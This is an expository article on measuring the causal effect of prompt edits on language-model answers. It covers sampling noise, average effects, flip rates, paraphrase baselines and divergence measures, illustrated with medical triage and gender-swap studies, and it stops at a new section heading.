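# Measuring the Causal Influence of a Prompt on a Language Model's Output

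## What it means for a prompt to cause an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A user gives it a prompt, and it returns an answer. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, the question and any supporting documents. People who build on these models or audit them often want to know how much some part of the prompt affected the answer. For example, they may ask whether a model would have recommended a different treatment if the patient had been a woman, or whether a politer request gets a longer reply. These are questions about cause and effect. Statisticians have spent half a century developing a vocabulary for such questions in medicine and economics, and most of it applies to prompts with little change. The main complication is that the same prompt can produce different answers.

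### The model as a distribution over answers

A model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has already written. A random draw picks one token, the program appends it, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y of L tokens, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, write this as

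P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x).

A prompt therefore has a probability distribution over possible answers, P(answer | prompt), and each output is one draw from it. Sampling noise is the variation among draws for the same prompt. Nobody can write out the full distribution for long answers, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. For a question with two possible answers, a hundred repetitions are enough to estimate the distribution fairly well.

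The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives each token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, and higher ones spread it out. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 at T = 1 have probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, and the model becomes an ordinary function from prompts to answers, as Beckers (2025) describes it in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*.

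In practice, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services still return varying answers at temperature 0. Some services also restrict the choice of temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error when a request sets the temperature to anything but its default, and Haiku 5.5 can do the same. With models like these, the way to deal with sampling noise is to send the same prompt many times.

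### Interventions, potential outcomes and averages

An intervention is a deliberate change to the prompt that leaves everything else the same. *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveys work that alters one aspect of a prompt at a time to learn what each component contributes. Suppose a clinic uses a model for triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, and its staff wonder whether a sentence about the patient's occupation affects the advice. Let prompt 1 be the original text and prompt 0 be the text without that sentence. Let Y equal 1 if the model answers "see a doctor" and 0 otherwise.

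Every case now has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome under prompt 1, and Y(0), the outcome under prompt 0. The treatment effect is their difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Its average over cases and over sampling noise is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y | do(prompt 1)] − E[Y | do(prompt 0)].

E stands for the expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that somebody set the prompt rather than found it in old conversations. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) gives the equivalent form E[Y₁ − Y₀], which goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s.

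The outcome can be anything one can score. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment on politeness in which Y is the length of the reply. The researchers classified each prompt as polite or not, wrote a counterpart with the opposite tone, sent both versions to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo at the same time and counted the tokens in each reply. Park and Zhou recommend defining outcomes as events, such as "this text is about politics", because a single token seldom means much.

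An average effect can hide large differences between prompts. In Park and Zhou's example, the instruction "Answer in a politically neutral tone" changes the output markedly when the rest of the prompt concerns politics and hardly at all when it does not. Its average effect over a mixed set of prompts therefore depends mostly on how many political ones the experimenter included. The average effect also depends on the model's score before the intervention. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) compares a model whose score falls from 0.9 to 0 with one whose score falls from 0.7 to 0 under the same intervention. Both scores fall as far as they can, but the average effects differ, so the paper also reports the effect as a share of the largest one possible.

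For categorical answers, many researchers instead report a flip rate, the share of cases where the model's answer differs between two versions of a prompt. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. 14.1% of its answers changed when they only paraphrased a sentence as a baseline.

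Either the flip rate or the average effect of an edit can be zero when the other is not. If an edit changes the advice for ten patients in a hundred from "stay at home" to "see a doctor" and for ten others the opposite way, the flip rate is 20% and the average effect is zero. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the average effect is a drop of 0.10. But "yes" is still the most likely answer, so a flip rate computed from the most likely answers misses the change, as Yang and colleagues point out.

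### Why prompts suit experiments and chat logs do not

In medicine, nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same patient, because a patient who took a drug cannot also have gone without it. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Clinical trials get around it by randomly assigning patients to large groups, so that the groups are similar on average, and then comparing them. An experimenter with a language model can run both versions of the same prompt, as often as the budget allows.

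Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) observe in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a system with no memory between requests responds only to its input and its own internal randomness, so who is asking matters only through what the input contains. Beckers accordingly represents the prompt as a root variable, one with no causes inside the causal model. Observing a complete prompt therefore gives the same distribution of answers as setting it, because the model computes P(answer | prompt) however the prompt came about. Prompts and retrieved documents are also easy to store, so researchers can replay an old request months later with one sentence changed.

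When the question concerns one feature of the prompt, that feature's correlation with the answer can differ from its causal effect, because features occur together in real conversations. Suppose a triage model recommends a doctor for 90% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and exclamation marks have no effect on its answers. Worried people use more exclamation marks. Among 100 logged messages with exclamation marks, 80 describe severe symptoms, and the model refers 76 of the 100 to a doctor. Among 100 without, only 20 describe severe symptoms, and the model refers 34. An analyst who compared the two groups would estimate the effect of exclamation marks as 0.42, when the true effect is zero. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, raise the same objection to choosing prompts by their past performance, since a prompt that people have tried mostly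 on easy queries will look better than it is. They argue that we should instead estimate how performance would change if the prompt changed and the query did not.

Analysts can partly correct for this by comparing similar cases. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) investigates whether curious questions from a model are associated with richer replies from users. It pairs conversations that share a broad topic and model family and are similar in earlier message length, number of earlier questions, position in the conversation and several other respects. The paper states that this balances only the factors the researchers could observe and cannot establish causality. In the triage example, matching on topic would not remove differences in the severity of symptoms.

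In logs that contain users' ratings, a user's taste can also influence both the choice of model and the score. In an example from Jin and Syrgkanis, a reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries more favorably. To correct for this, Jin and Syrgkanis replay the models on stored inputs and take the scoring from a small experiment that assigns models at random. Under their assumptions, those two sources are enough to recover the causal comparison, and the logs only make the estimate more precise.

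Causal effects are harder to measure in long conversations. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll whom a researcher has randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so their conversations become very different because of who they are. Randomising the chatbot's instructions reveals the effect of the assignment, but finding the effect of the rudeness each person actually met requires further assumptions. Prompts have the same problem, because by the fifth message the prompt contains everything the user has said so far. An experimenter can still freeze a transcript, edit one line and measure the effect on the next answer. This doesn't show how the conversation would have continued, since a live user would have replied differently to the altered answer.

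### Three kinds of causal question

Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language models. Questions of association are about whether a feature of the prompt and a feature of the answer occur together. They concern P(y | x), in the notation tabulated in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), and can be answered from logs. Questions of intervention are about what happens on average if someone changes the prompt. They concern P(y | do(x)), and answering them requires an experiment or, in its place, strong assumptions. Counterfactual questions are about a single occasion, such as what the answer would have been under the other prompt, given that this patient's prompt produced this answer.

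Joshi and colleagues insist that evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. The exclamation marks example showed how badly an association can mislead about an intervention. An average effect can mislead just as badly about a single case, though less obviously. Suppose a clinic establishes that deleting the sentence about occupation lowers the share of "see a doctor" answers by 12 percentage points. A patient who received that advice asks whether the sentence caused it. The average effect is not enough to tell, because deleting the sentence might have changed this patient's answer or only other people's.

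Researchers also disagree about how to determine what a model would have answered if given a different prompt. Beckers would run the model on the other prompt and treat whatever it produces as an answer it might have given. There is usually a range of such answers, and the original draw does not narrow it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) instead generates the second answer with the same random numbers that produced the first, a technique known as coupled sampling. At temperature 0, both methods give the same result if the service is actually deterministic, because each prompt then has only one answer.

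### A worked example

For a single patient in the triage example, the clinic's staff run prompt 1 a hundred times and get "see a doctor" in 62 of the answers. They run prompt 0, which omits the sentence about occupation, another hundred times and get it in 50. The estimated effect for this patient is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12.

How far could sampling noise alone have moved that figure? For two independent sets of samples the standard error of the difference is

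√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, or ±0.14. It runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.26. Since zero lies inside, chance alone could explain the difference. So could a real effect of 0.2, and the staff would be wrong to conclude that the sentence is harmless. They need more samples. Four hundred per version would halve the interval to ±0.07, and the same two percentages would then be hard to put down to luck. No number of repetitions on this one patient, however, will tell them about the next patient.

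A more casual test is to run the prompt once with the sentence and once without it, and see whether the answer changes. Rauba and colleagues warn against this common practice, and the triage example shows why. If the true probabilities are 0.62 for the unedited prompt and 0.50 for the edited one, the two answers will differ half the time. But two runs of the unedited prompt will differ 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38), so a single changed answer is almost no evidence that the sentence had an effect.

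The effect also depends on the temperature. If those probabilities hold at T = 1 and the advice depends on a choice between two tokens, then at T = 0.5 they become 0.73 and 0.50, and the effect nearly doubles to 0.23 even though the prompts are the same. Beckers remarks that different settings effectively make different models, and a report of a prompt effect is incomplete if it omits the settings.

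### Effects that ought to be there

Suppose further sampling confirms the effect of 0.12. Whether that is bad news depends on what the edit removed. If the missing sentence mentioned crushing chest pain, 0.12 would be alarmingly small, because removing that symptom changes the question and should change the answer. If it mentioned that the patient teaches geography, any effect would be suspect. Rauba and colleagues worry about patients with nearly identical records who receive drastically different treatment plans because of minor grammatical differences. Many details fall between these extremes. A patient's occupation, for example, is medically relevant if it involves asbestos. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures sensitivity but not whether the sensitivity is appropriate. Someone who knows what the user wanted and what the task requires has to judge that.

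Three further terms describe what people usually hope to learn from such measurements. Faithfulness to the request means that the answer does what the user asked and changes as it should when the request changes. Faithfulness of an explanation means that the reasons a model gives are the ones that influenced its answer. Internal consistency means that a model's outputs agree with each other, whether across repeated samples, across rewordings, or between an answer and its explanation. A triage model could be highly consistent while sending every caller to a doctor regardless of the complaint.

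## Choosing what to change and what to compare it with

"Does the patient's gender matter?" is too vague to test until an experimenter turns it into two prompts that differ in gender. The experimenter can replace "he" with "she" throughout, add a line reading "Gender: female", change the patient's first name, or delete every sign of gender. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) instructed a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to swap the gender in a patient's record, "making no other changes", and in a separate condition to remove the gender markers. Swapping compares a man with a woman, while removal compares a patient of stated gender with one of unstated gender, so the results can differ. If a model treated every unlabelled patient as male, removing the markers from a man's record would not change its output, but swapping them might change it a lot.

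The choice of cases matters as much as the edit. Swapping the gender in a record about ovarian cancer produces nonsense, so a change in the model's output is reasonable. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore excluded gendered conditions and any record that mentioned pregnancy, menstruation or gender-relevant organs. Yang and colleagues similarly kept only diagnostic medical exam questions in which gender has no clinical bearing.

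These decisions might turn the vague question into this one: in records that concern no gendered condition, how much does replacing every masculine word with its feminine counterpart change the probability that this model, at temperature 0.7, tells the patient to come to the clinic?

### Why every edit is a compound treatment

Even that contrast changes more than the patient's gender. A language model receives only text, so changing the gender always means changing the wording, and the new words may be rarer than the old ones or fit differently into the sentence. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment, a term from epidemiology for an intervention that changes the variable of interest along with something else.

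VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, illustrate the problem with surgery. Different surgeons perform the same operation with different results, so a patient's outcome "under surgery" depends on who operates. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome when a patient receives treatment a in version k. The version can be ignored only if

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

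for every patient, every treatment a and every pair of versions k and k′. VanderWeele's name for this condition is treatment variation irrelevance. For a prompt, a is the patient's gender and k is the wording that conveys it. If "she" in the text leads to "see a doctor" and "Gender: female" in the header leads to "stay at home", the condition fails, and "the effect of gender" does not refer to any one number. The condition can also hold for one outcome and fail for another. Two wordings might produce the same triage decision and replies of very different lengths.

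Editing one detail of a prompt can also change what the model assumes about details left unstated. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied only the price of a product, in eleven steps from zero to twice the normal price, for 40 products. As the price rose, so did the model's answers for what the shopper had paid last time, the price of the competing product and the number of days until the item expired. These do go together in shops, but measuring the effect of price alone requires holding them fixed. The simulated demand curve was also wrong, rising and then falling as the price increased, whereas about a thousand human respondents bought steadily less. Swapping a patient's gender could have similar side effects if the text leaves the patient's job, build or medical history unstated.

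Some theorists think such effects are well defined. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Judea Pearl argues that obesity can have a well-defined effect even if nobody specifies the intervention that changes it. He was disputing epidemiologists' argument that the effect of body mass index on mortality is ill-defined because different ways of reaching the same index may lead to different outcomes. Applied to prompts, Pearl's view would mean that gender has an effect of its own and that clumsy wording only makes it harder to estimate. On either view, the raw difference between two prompts mixes the effect of gender with the effect of its wording, so the disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem.

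### Three remedies

Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the causal inference literature: specifying the edit more precisely, varying the wording to check that the effect is stable, and averaging the effect over wordings.

To specify the change tightly, a researcher has to study a particular edit, such as replacing "male" with "female" in the first line of the record, rather than "gender" in general. The effect of that edit is well defined, but we can infer little from it about a record that conveys gender through a name. The researcher can also spell out background details that might otherwise shift, but this worked imperfectly for Gui and Toubia. Adding demographic details to their prompts improved the demand curve without fully correcting it, and mentioning a competitor's price gave that price more weight in the simulated decision than it would have for a real shopper. They had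 more success when they told the model about the design of the experiment. An auditor can seldom do the same, because a model that has been told that gender is under test may not behave as it does with ordinary patients.

An experimenter can check whether an effect is stable by writing the same change in several ways. If five versions of the gender swap all raise the referral rate by between 2 and 3 percentage points, the wording hardly matters and the experimenter can report one number. If the effects run from −5 to +12 points, the experimenter should report the range, because no single number describes them.

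Averaging allows the versions to have different effects. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who cannot choose the surgeon may care most about the average result of surgery, and so may a health service that cannot send everyone to its best surgeon. But the average depends on how common each version is. If pronouns alone have an effect of 0.02 and an explicit label has an effect of 0.10, the average is 0.06 when the two are equally common and 0.028 when nine records in ten use pronouns alone. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) similarly defines the effect of a piece of language as its average over all possible variations of the surrounding text, and warns that a poor model of that text biases the estimate.

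### A paraphrase as a placebo

Yang and colleagues adopt a form of averaging and add a control. They measure how much the answers change after the edit of interest and after a rewording that should make no difference. The rewording works like a placebo in a drug trial, so only the change beyond what it produces counts as evidence about gender. The rewording will probably have some effect, since *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

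Every case therefore needs three prompts: the original, the edited version and the paraphrase. If d is some measure of how far apart two answers or answer distributions lie, the quantity of interest for one case is

Δ = d(original, edited) − d(original, paraphrase).

The test is whether Δ is above zero on average. For measures such as the flip rate, which are defined only for a whole set of cases, Yang and colleagues compare the two overall values instead.

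The paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit does, because heavier rewording flips more answers by itself. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reword 100 patient records to five different degrees and gave these versions to Llama-3.1-8B. When the paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, 6% of the model's answers about whether the patient could manage at home flipped; when they changed 60%, 14% flipped. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a thorough paraphrase would therefore make the swap's effect look too small, and a paraphrase that changed much less text than the edit would make the edit's effect look too large.

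They matched the amount of change case by case. A program counted the tokens that the edit had changed, then GPT-5.2 made up to 50 attempts at a paraphrase of the same extent, with the program reporting how close each one came. The target was a match within half a percentage point. In one record, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token of 58, and the matched paraphrase also changes one, turning her "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

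Yang and colleagues also used a simpler control, a fixed and irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt. For the patient records it was "A family member came with me to the appointment." Such a sentence is easy to add and leaves the original wording intact, but its length is unrelated to the size of the edit. Using two controls has a precedent in the social sciences. *Causal Inference with Two Versions of Treatment* (2017) recounts Donald Campbell's 1969 suggestion that researchers deliberately pick two control groups that differ in some unmeasured respect, to show that this respect doesn't matter. Here the two controls differ in how much text they change, which has a considerable effect on the results below.

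On the exam questions, the 14.9% and 14.1% flip rates come to about 137 and 130 changed answers, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.27). Those rates are for the smaller of two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, which has 8 billion parameters. The larger model, with 70 billion, changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Most of the raw flip rate would therefore have appeared without the gender swap, but the swap probably caused a small part of it in the larger model, so the experiment does not show that gender swaps and paraphrases have the same effect in general.

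### MedPerturb, with and without the baseline

Yang and colleagues' main test case was the MedPerturb study. Gourabathina and colleagues had asked four language models and 36 medical students three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to order something such as a test or a referral. Besides the gender edits, they made two style edits. An "uncertain" version added hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of", and a "colorful" one added exclamations and words like "really". No student saw two versions of the same case.

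The study concluded that gender and style edits influenced the models more than the students. The measure was mutual information, which indicates how well the answer to the original record predicts the answer to the edited one, and it was higher for the students on nearly every question and edit. But when GPT-4 had turned a record into a dialogue or a summary, the students changed their recommendations much more than the models did.

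Mutual information has a weakness here, because its maximum depends on how varied the answers are. Someone whose answers all stay the same after the edit scores ln 2, or about 0.69, if half of them are yes, but only 0.056 if 99% are. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or referrals, so lopsided answers may explain part of their low score.

Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style comparison on 100 of the records with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Four edits, three questions, two models and five ways of measuring change gave 120 tests against the matched paraphrase. Since some of so many tests would succeed by luck, they lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.004. Five tests passed, all of them for the colorful style on the smaller model. Neither gender edit passed on any question. The apparent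 effects depended heavily on the standard of comparison:

| Compared with | What this accounts for | Edits that exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| The same record, sampled again | Sampling noise | Both style edits on all questions and both models; the gender swap on two of three questions, larger model only |
| The record plus a fixed sentence | Sensitivity to a small, irrelevant addition | Both style edits on some questions; neither gender edit |
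| A matched paraphrase | Sensitivity to rewording of similar extent | The colorful edit on two of three questions, smaller model only |

The top row covers 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, the paraphrase test did not show that the edit had a larger effect than a paraphrase. An experimenter who had sampled every prompt many times, as the triage clinic did in the worked example, would have ruled out chance but could still have mistaken a reaction to wording for a reaction to gender. Yang and colleagues caution that the two tests differ in other ways. The test against sampling noise used ten sampled answers per prompt and checked only whether two sets of answers differed. Most of the paraphrase tests that found anything used the model's token probabilities, and all the paraphrase tests checked whether one difference was larger than another. Some of the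 12 results may be due to these differences between the tests.

This re-analysis undermines one reading of MedPerturb, that the models respond to gender in particular. It does not undermine the comparison with medical students, because Yang and colleagues collected no human answers to paraphrased records. Models could be more easily swayed than the students by any change of wording, gendered or not. That interpretation fits the "brittleness" to non-clinical features of language that Gourabathina and colleagues themselves described.

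### Can the test detect a real effect?

A test that finds so few effects might be unable to detect them. Yang and colleagues checked this with a positive control, an edit whose effect the method must detect if it works. They swapped the patient's gender as before but asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger in 96%. These rates were 84 and 96 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline.

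For a negative control, they kept the question about gender and made the patient one year older, such as 29 instead of 28. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no excess over the paraphrase. The fifth barely crossed the 0.05 threshold (p = 0.046), which is about what chance would produce across several tests.

However, the positive control is very easy to detect. Almost any test would find an edit that reverses nearly every answer, while the clinical effects in dispute involve a few answers in a hundred. Better evidence that the method can find small effects comes from Bias-in-Bios, a much larger set of professional biographies, where it detected a gender effect that rarely changed the model's answer.

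### How much a null result can bear

The sample of 100 records limits what the MedPerturb result can show. Suppose a paraphrase flips 6% of answers and a gender swap flips a few more. If the two kinds of flip occur independently, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of around 3.4 percentage points. At the corrected threshold, the swap would have to flip about nine more answers per hundred patients than the paraphrase for the difference to be detected. A hospital would want to know about an effect half that size. Measures based on probabilities are more sensitive than flip counts, but Yang and colleagues still describe their null results as a failure to distinguish the edit from the baseline, which doesn't necessarily mean the edit has no effect.

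In their re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios about decisions such as approving a request, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, enough to turn an even chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 demographic contrasts, including this one, exceeded the matched paraphrase at the corrected threshold. Those tests compared only the size of the changes, not their direction. A change of race could push most answers the same way and so help or harm a group overall, even if paraphrases change the answers just as much but push some up and others down.

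Paraphrases can also change the meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even a slight rewording of a medical record may alter the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. For example, "fairly intense" pain may not be quite the same complaint as "somewhat intense" pain. A model that reacts to such a difference is responding to content. Including that response in the baseline makes the baseline too high, so real effects of gender are harder to detect.

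For the style edits, the error is probably in the opposite direction. These edits changed so much of the text that GPT-5.2 often could not write a paraphrase that changed as much. Among the 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 had a paraphrase within tolerance, and the paraphrases for the rest changed too little. In the sneezing example, the colorful version required 222 token changes to a 58-token message, while the closest acceptable paraphrase required 142. This makes the baseline easier to exceed, which strengthens the null results for the uncertain style and weakens the few positive results for the colorful one. The gender swaps and removals do not have this problem, since 196 of their 200 paraphrases matched.

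The scoring method can also inflate the baseline. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates when a program scored the answers by the probabilities of the options. When another language model read the answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording had come from the scoring, but some of it was real. People who read a sample of the answers found that for 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Experimenters should therefore score edited and paraphrased prompts in the same way, and read some of the answers to check that the flips they count are changes in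 substance.

Researchers also can't borrow a baseline from another study. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that sensitivity to wording varies with the model, dataset, question type and kind of rewording, and that answers to subjective questions are less stable than answers to objective ones. The rate at which paraphrasing changes answers on medical exams would therefore be a poor control for a survey of opinions.

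Finally, comparing a change of gender with a paraphrase doesn't settle whether a model is ready to advise patients. Suppose a model gives 15 women in 100 a different diagnosis from the one it would have given an otherwise identical man. That difference still matters to those women, even if changing an adjective would have altered as many diagnoses. A model that is too sensitive to gender isn't ready to advise patients, and neither is one that is too sensitive to every change in the prompt. The comparison helps the developer tell these problems apart, which matters because they need different remedies.

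### When a language model does the editing

A simple program can swap "he" for "she", but making a message sound more anxious or more educated usually takes a language model, which tends to alter other things too. It may correct the spelling, tidy the punctuation or shorten the sentences, and the experimenter measures the combined effect of all the changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose to rewrite the text twice. They developed the method for reward models, programs that score the answers of a language model, often so that it can learn from the scores. Let y be a text that has some attribute, R its score, Re(y, 0) a rewrite without the attribute, and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) a second rewrite that puts the attribute back. The obvious estimate of the attribute's effect is R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)), the original compared with its rewrite. They use

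R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

instead. Both texts in this comparison have passed through the rewriting model, so if it always corrects the spelling, both have correct spelling and the correction cancels out. For a text that lacks the attribute at the start, the order is reversed.

To test this, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose effect was known, so they used whether a movie review begins with a vowel, which should have no effect. They then added typing errors only to the reviews that began with one. One badly misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o, asked only to change the opening, also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Judged by this single rewrite, beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Over the whole set, the error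 of the single-rewrite estimate grew as they added more typing errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. The second rewrite is cheap, since producing both rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

The cancellation relies on two assumptions. The rewriting model must introduce the same kinds of side change in both directions, and those changes must add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. If the model makes messages more apologetic when it rewrites a man's as a woman's, but not when it rewrites a woman's as a man's, the effect of the apologies stays in the estimate. Reber and colleagues present their proof as showing only that the method can work under some conditions. The second assumption needs particular care when the outcome is the probability of an answer, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If correct spelling alone already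 brings the probability of "see a doctor" to 0.98, the attribute can raise it by at most 0.02.

Rewriting twice also provides a check, because the twice-rewritten text has the same attribute as the original. Any difference between the model's answers to those two texts, beyond sampling noise, comes from the rewriting. A matched paraphrase is still needed, because both rewrites can have perfect spelling yet differ in the particular words that express the patient's gender, and the model may be reacting to those words.

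## Measuring the change when answers are short

Comparing the effect of an edit with that of a paraphrase requires a measure of how much two answers differ. When a model must reply "yes" or "no", or pick one letter from a list, an experimenter can often read the probability of each option directly and compare the probabilities before and after the edit. There are several measures of this difference, and the effect of an edit can appear large on one and absent on another.

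### Comparing probabilities case by case

Suppose a triage model gives "see a doctor" a probability of 0.95 for the original message and 0.85 for the edited one. The most likely answer is the same, so the flip rate is 0. Let P be the original distribution and Q the edited one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) ln(P(k) / Q(k)),

where k runs over the possible answers. For this patient it is

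0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.85) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.15) ≈ 0.051 nats.

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Here KL(Q‖P) is 0.070 nats. It also has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the edited prompt rules out an answer that was possible before. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

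JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

In the example, M is 0.90 for yes and 0.10 for no, and the JSD is about 0.021 bits. The JSD ranges from 0 to 1 in bits and from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69) in nats, so a reported value is hard to interpret without its unit.

Neither divergence is proportional to the change in probability. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 is also ten percentage points and changes which answer is most likely, but its KL divergence is only 0.020 nats and its JSD 0.007 bits. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 scores higher because it triples the probability of "no". Someone who cares about rare errors may want a measure that gives weight to that increase, while someone who sees only the most likely answer may not.

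A flip does require a minimum divergence. *ProvenAI* (2026), which measures how much each retrieved document contributes to an answer, proves that when a model gives its top choice a probability of at least 1 − ε, changing that choice requires a KL divergence of at least 2(½ − ε)². For a starting probability of 0.95, the bound is 0.405 nats, eight times the divergence in the triage example. However, the divergence can be positive even when the answer stays the same.

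### Comparing the answers themselves

Mutual information and the phi coefficient use only the final answers. Both describe how well the answers to the original prompts predict the answers to the edited ones, so they need a whole set of cases. Let p_ab be the share of cases in which the original answer is a and the edited answer is b, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let r_a be the share of original answers equal to a, and s_b the share of edited answers equal to b. Then

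MI = Σ p_ab ln(p_ab / (r_a s_b)),

φ = (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / √(r₁r₀s₁s₀).

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data. It ranges from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement, with 0 meaning no relation.

Suppose a model says yes to half of 100 patients, and an edit to the prompt changes ten answers from yes to no and ten from no to yes. The flip rate is 20%, phi is 0.6 and the mutual information is 0.19 nats. If the edit instead changed 40 answers each way, the flip rate would be 80% and phi would be −0.6, but the mutual information would still be 0.19 nats. Mutual information measures how well the original answers predict the edited ones, and they predict equally well whether 80% of answers reverse or 80% stay the same.

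This happened in Yang and colleagues' positive control, where the gender swap reversed nearly all of the larger Llama model's answers. Phi was 1.92 lower for the swap than for the paraphrase, and the largest possible gap is 2. Mutual information was only 0.22 lower.

Phi barely distinguishes a one-sided effect from a balanced one. If all 20 changes in the example went from yes to no, phi would be 0.65 instead of 0.6. Phi is also unstable when nearly every answer is the same. In the MedPerturb records, the smaller Llama model recommended tests or referrals for 99 of 100 patients. Removing the patient's gender changed one fewer answer than the matched paraphrase did, and that difference of one answer shifted phi by 1.00.

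### Keeping track of direction

None of these measures shows whether an edit makes "yes" more or less likely. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which in the triage example fall from 2.94 to 1.73. Let Δᵢ be the log-odds for the edited version of case i minus the log-odds for its baseline version. Let dᵢ be +1 if the edit turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man. The model is

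Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is whatever the direction of the swap doesn't explain. With this coding, the estimate of β is the average of dᵢΔᵢ. The coding matters, because if being female lowers the log-odds by 0.5, swaps to female give −0.5 and swaps to male give +0.5. A plain average over equal numbers of both would be zero, while β is −0.5.

The coding can't prevent cancellation when the same edit has opposite effects on different prompts. For example, an experimenter might rewrite the records of two male patients as female. The probability of "see a doctor" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 for one patient and rises from 0.85 to 0.95 for the other. The log-odds change by −1.21 and +1.21, so β is zero. The JSD is 0.021 bits for each patient, and so is the average. Because a divergence is never negative, it can't cancel across patients, but it also can't show whose probability rose.

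| Measure | Computed from | Fall from 0.95 to 0.85 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Final answers | 0 | Changes that leave the most likely answer in place |
| KL divergence | Probabilities | 0.051 nats | Direction |
| JSD | Probabilities | 0.021 bits | Direction |
| Mutual information | Final answers over many cases | Needs many cases | The difference between agreement and reversal |
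| Phi | Final answers over many cases | Needs many cases | Whether changes favor yes or no |
| Regression coefficient | Log-odds and the direction of the edit | −1.21 if coded +1 | Opposite effects on different cases |

### Which measures find small effects?

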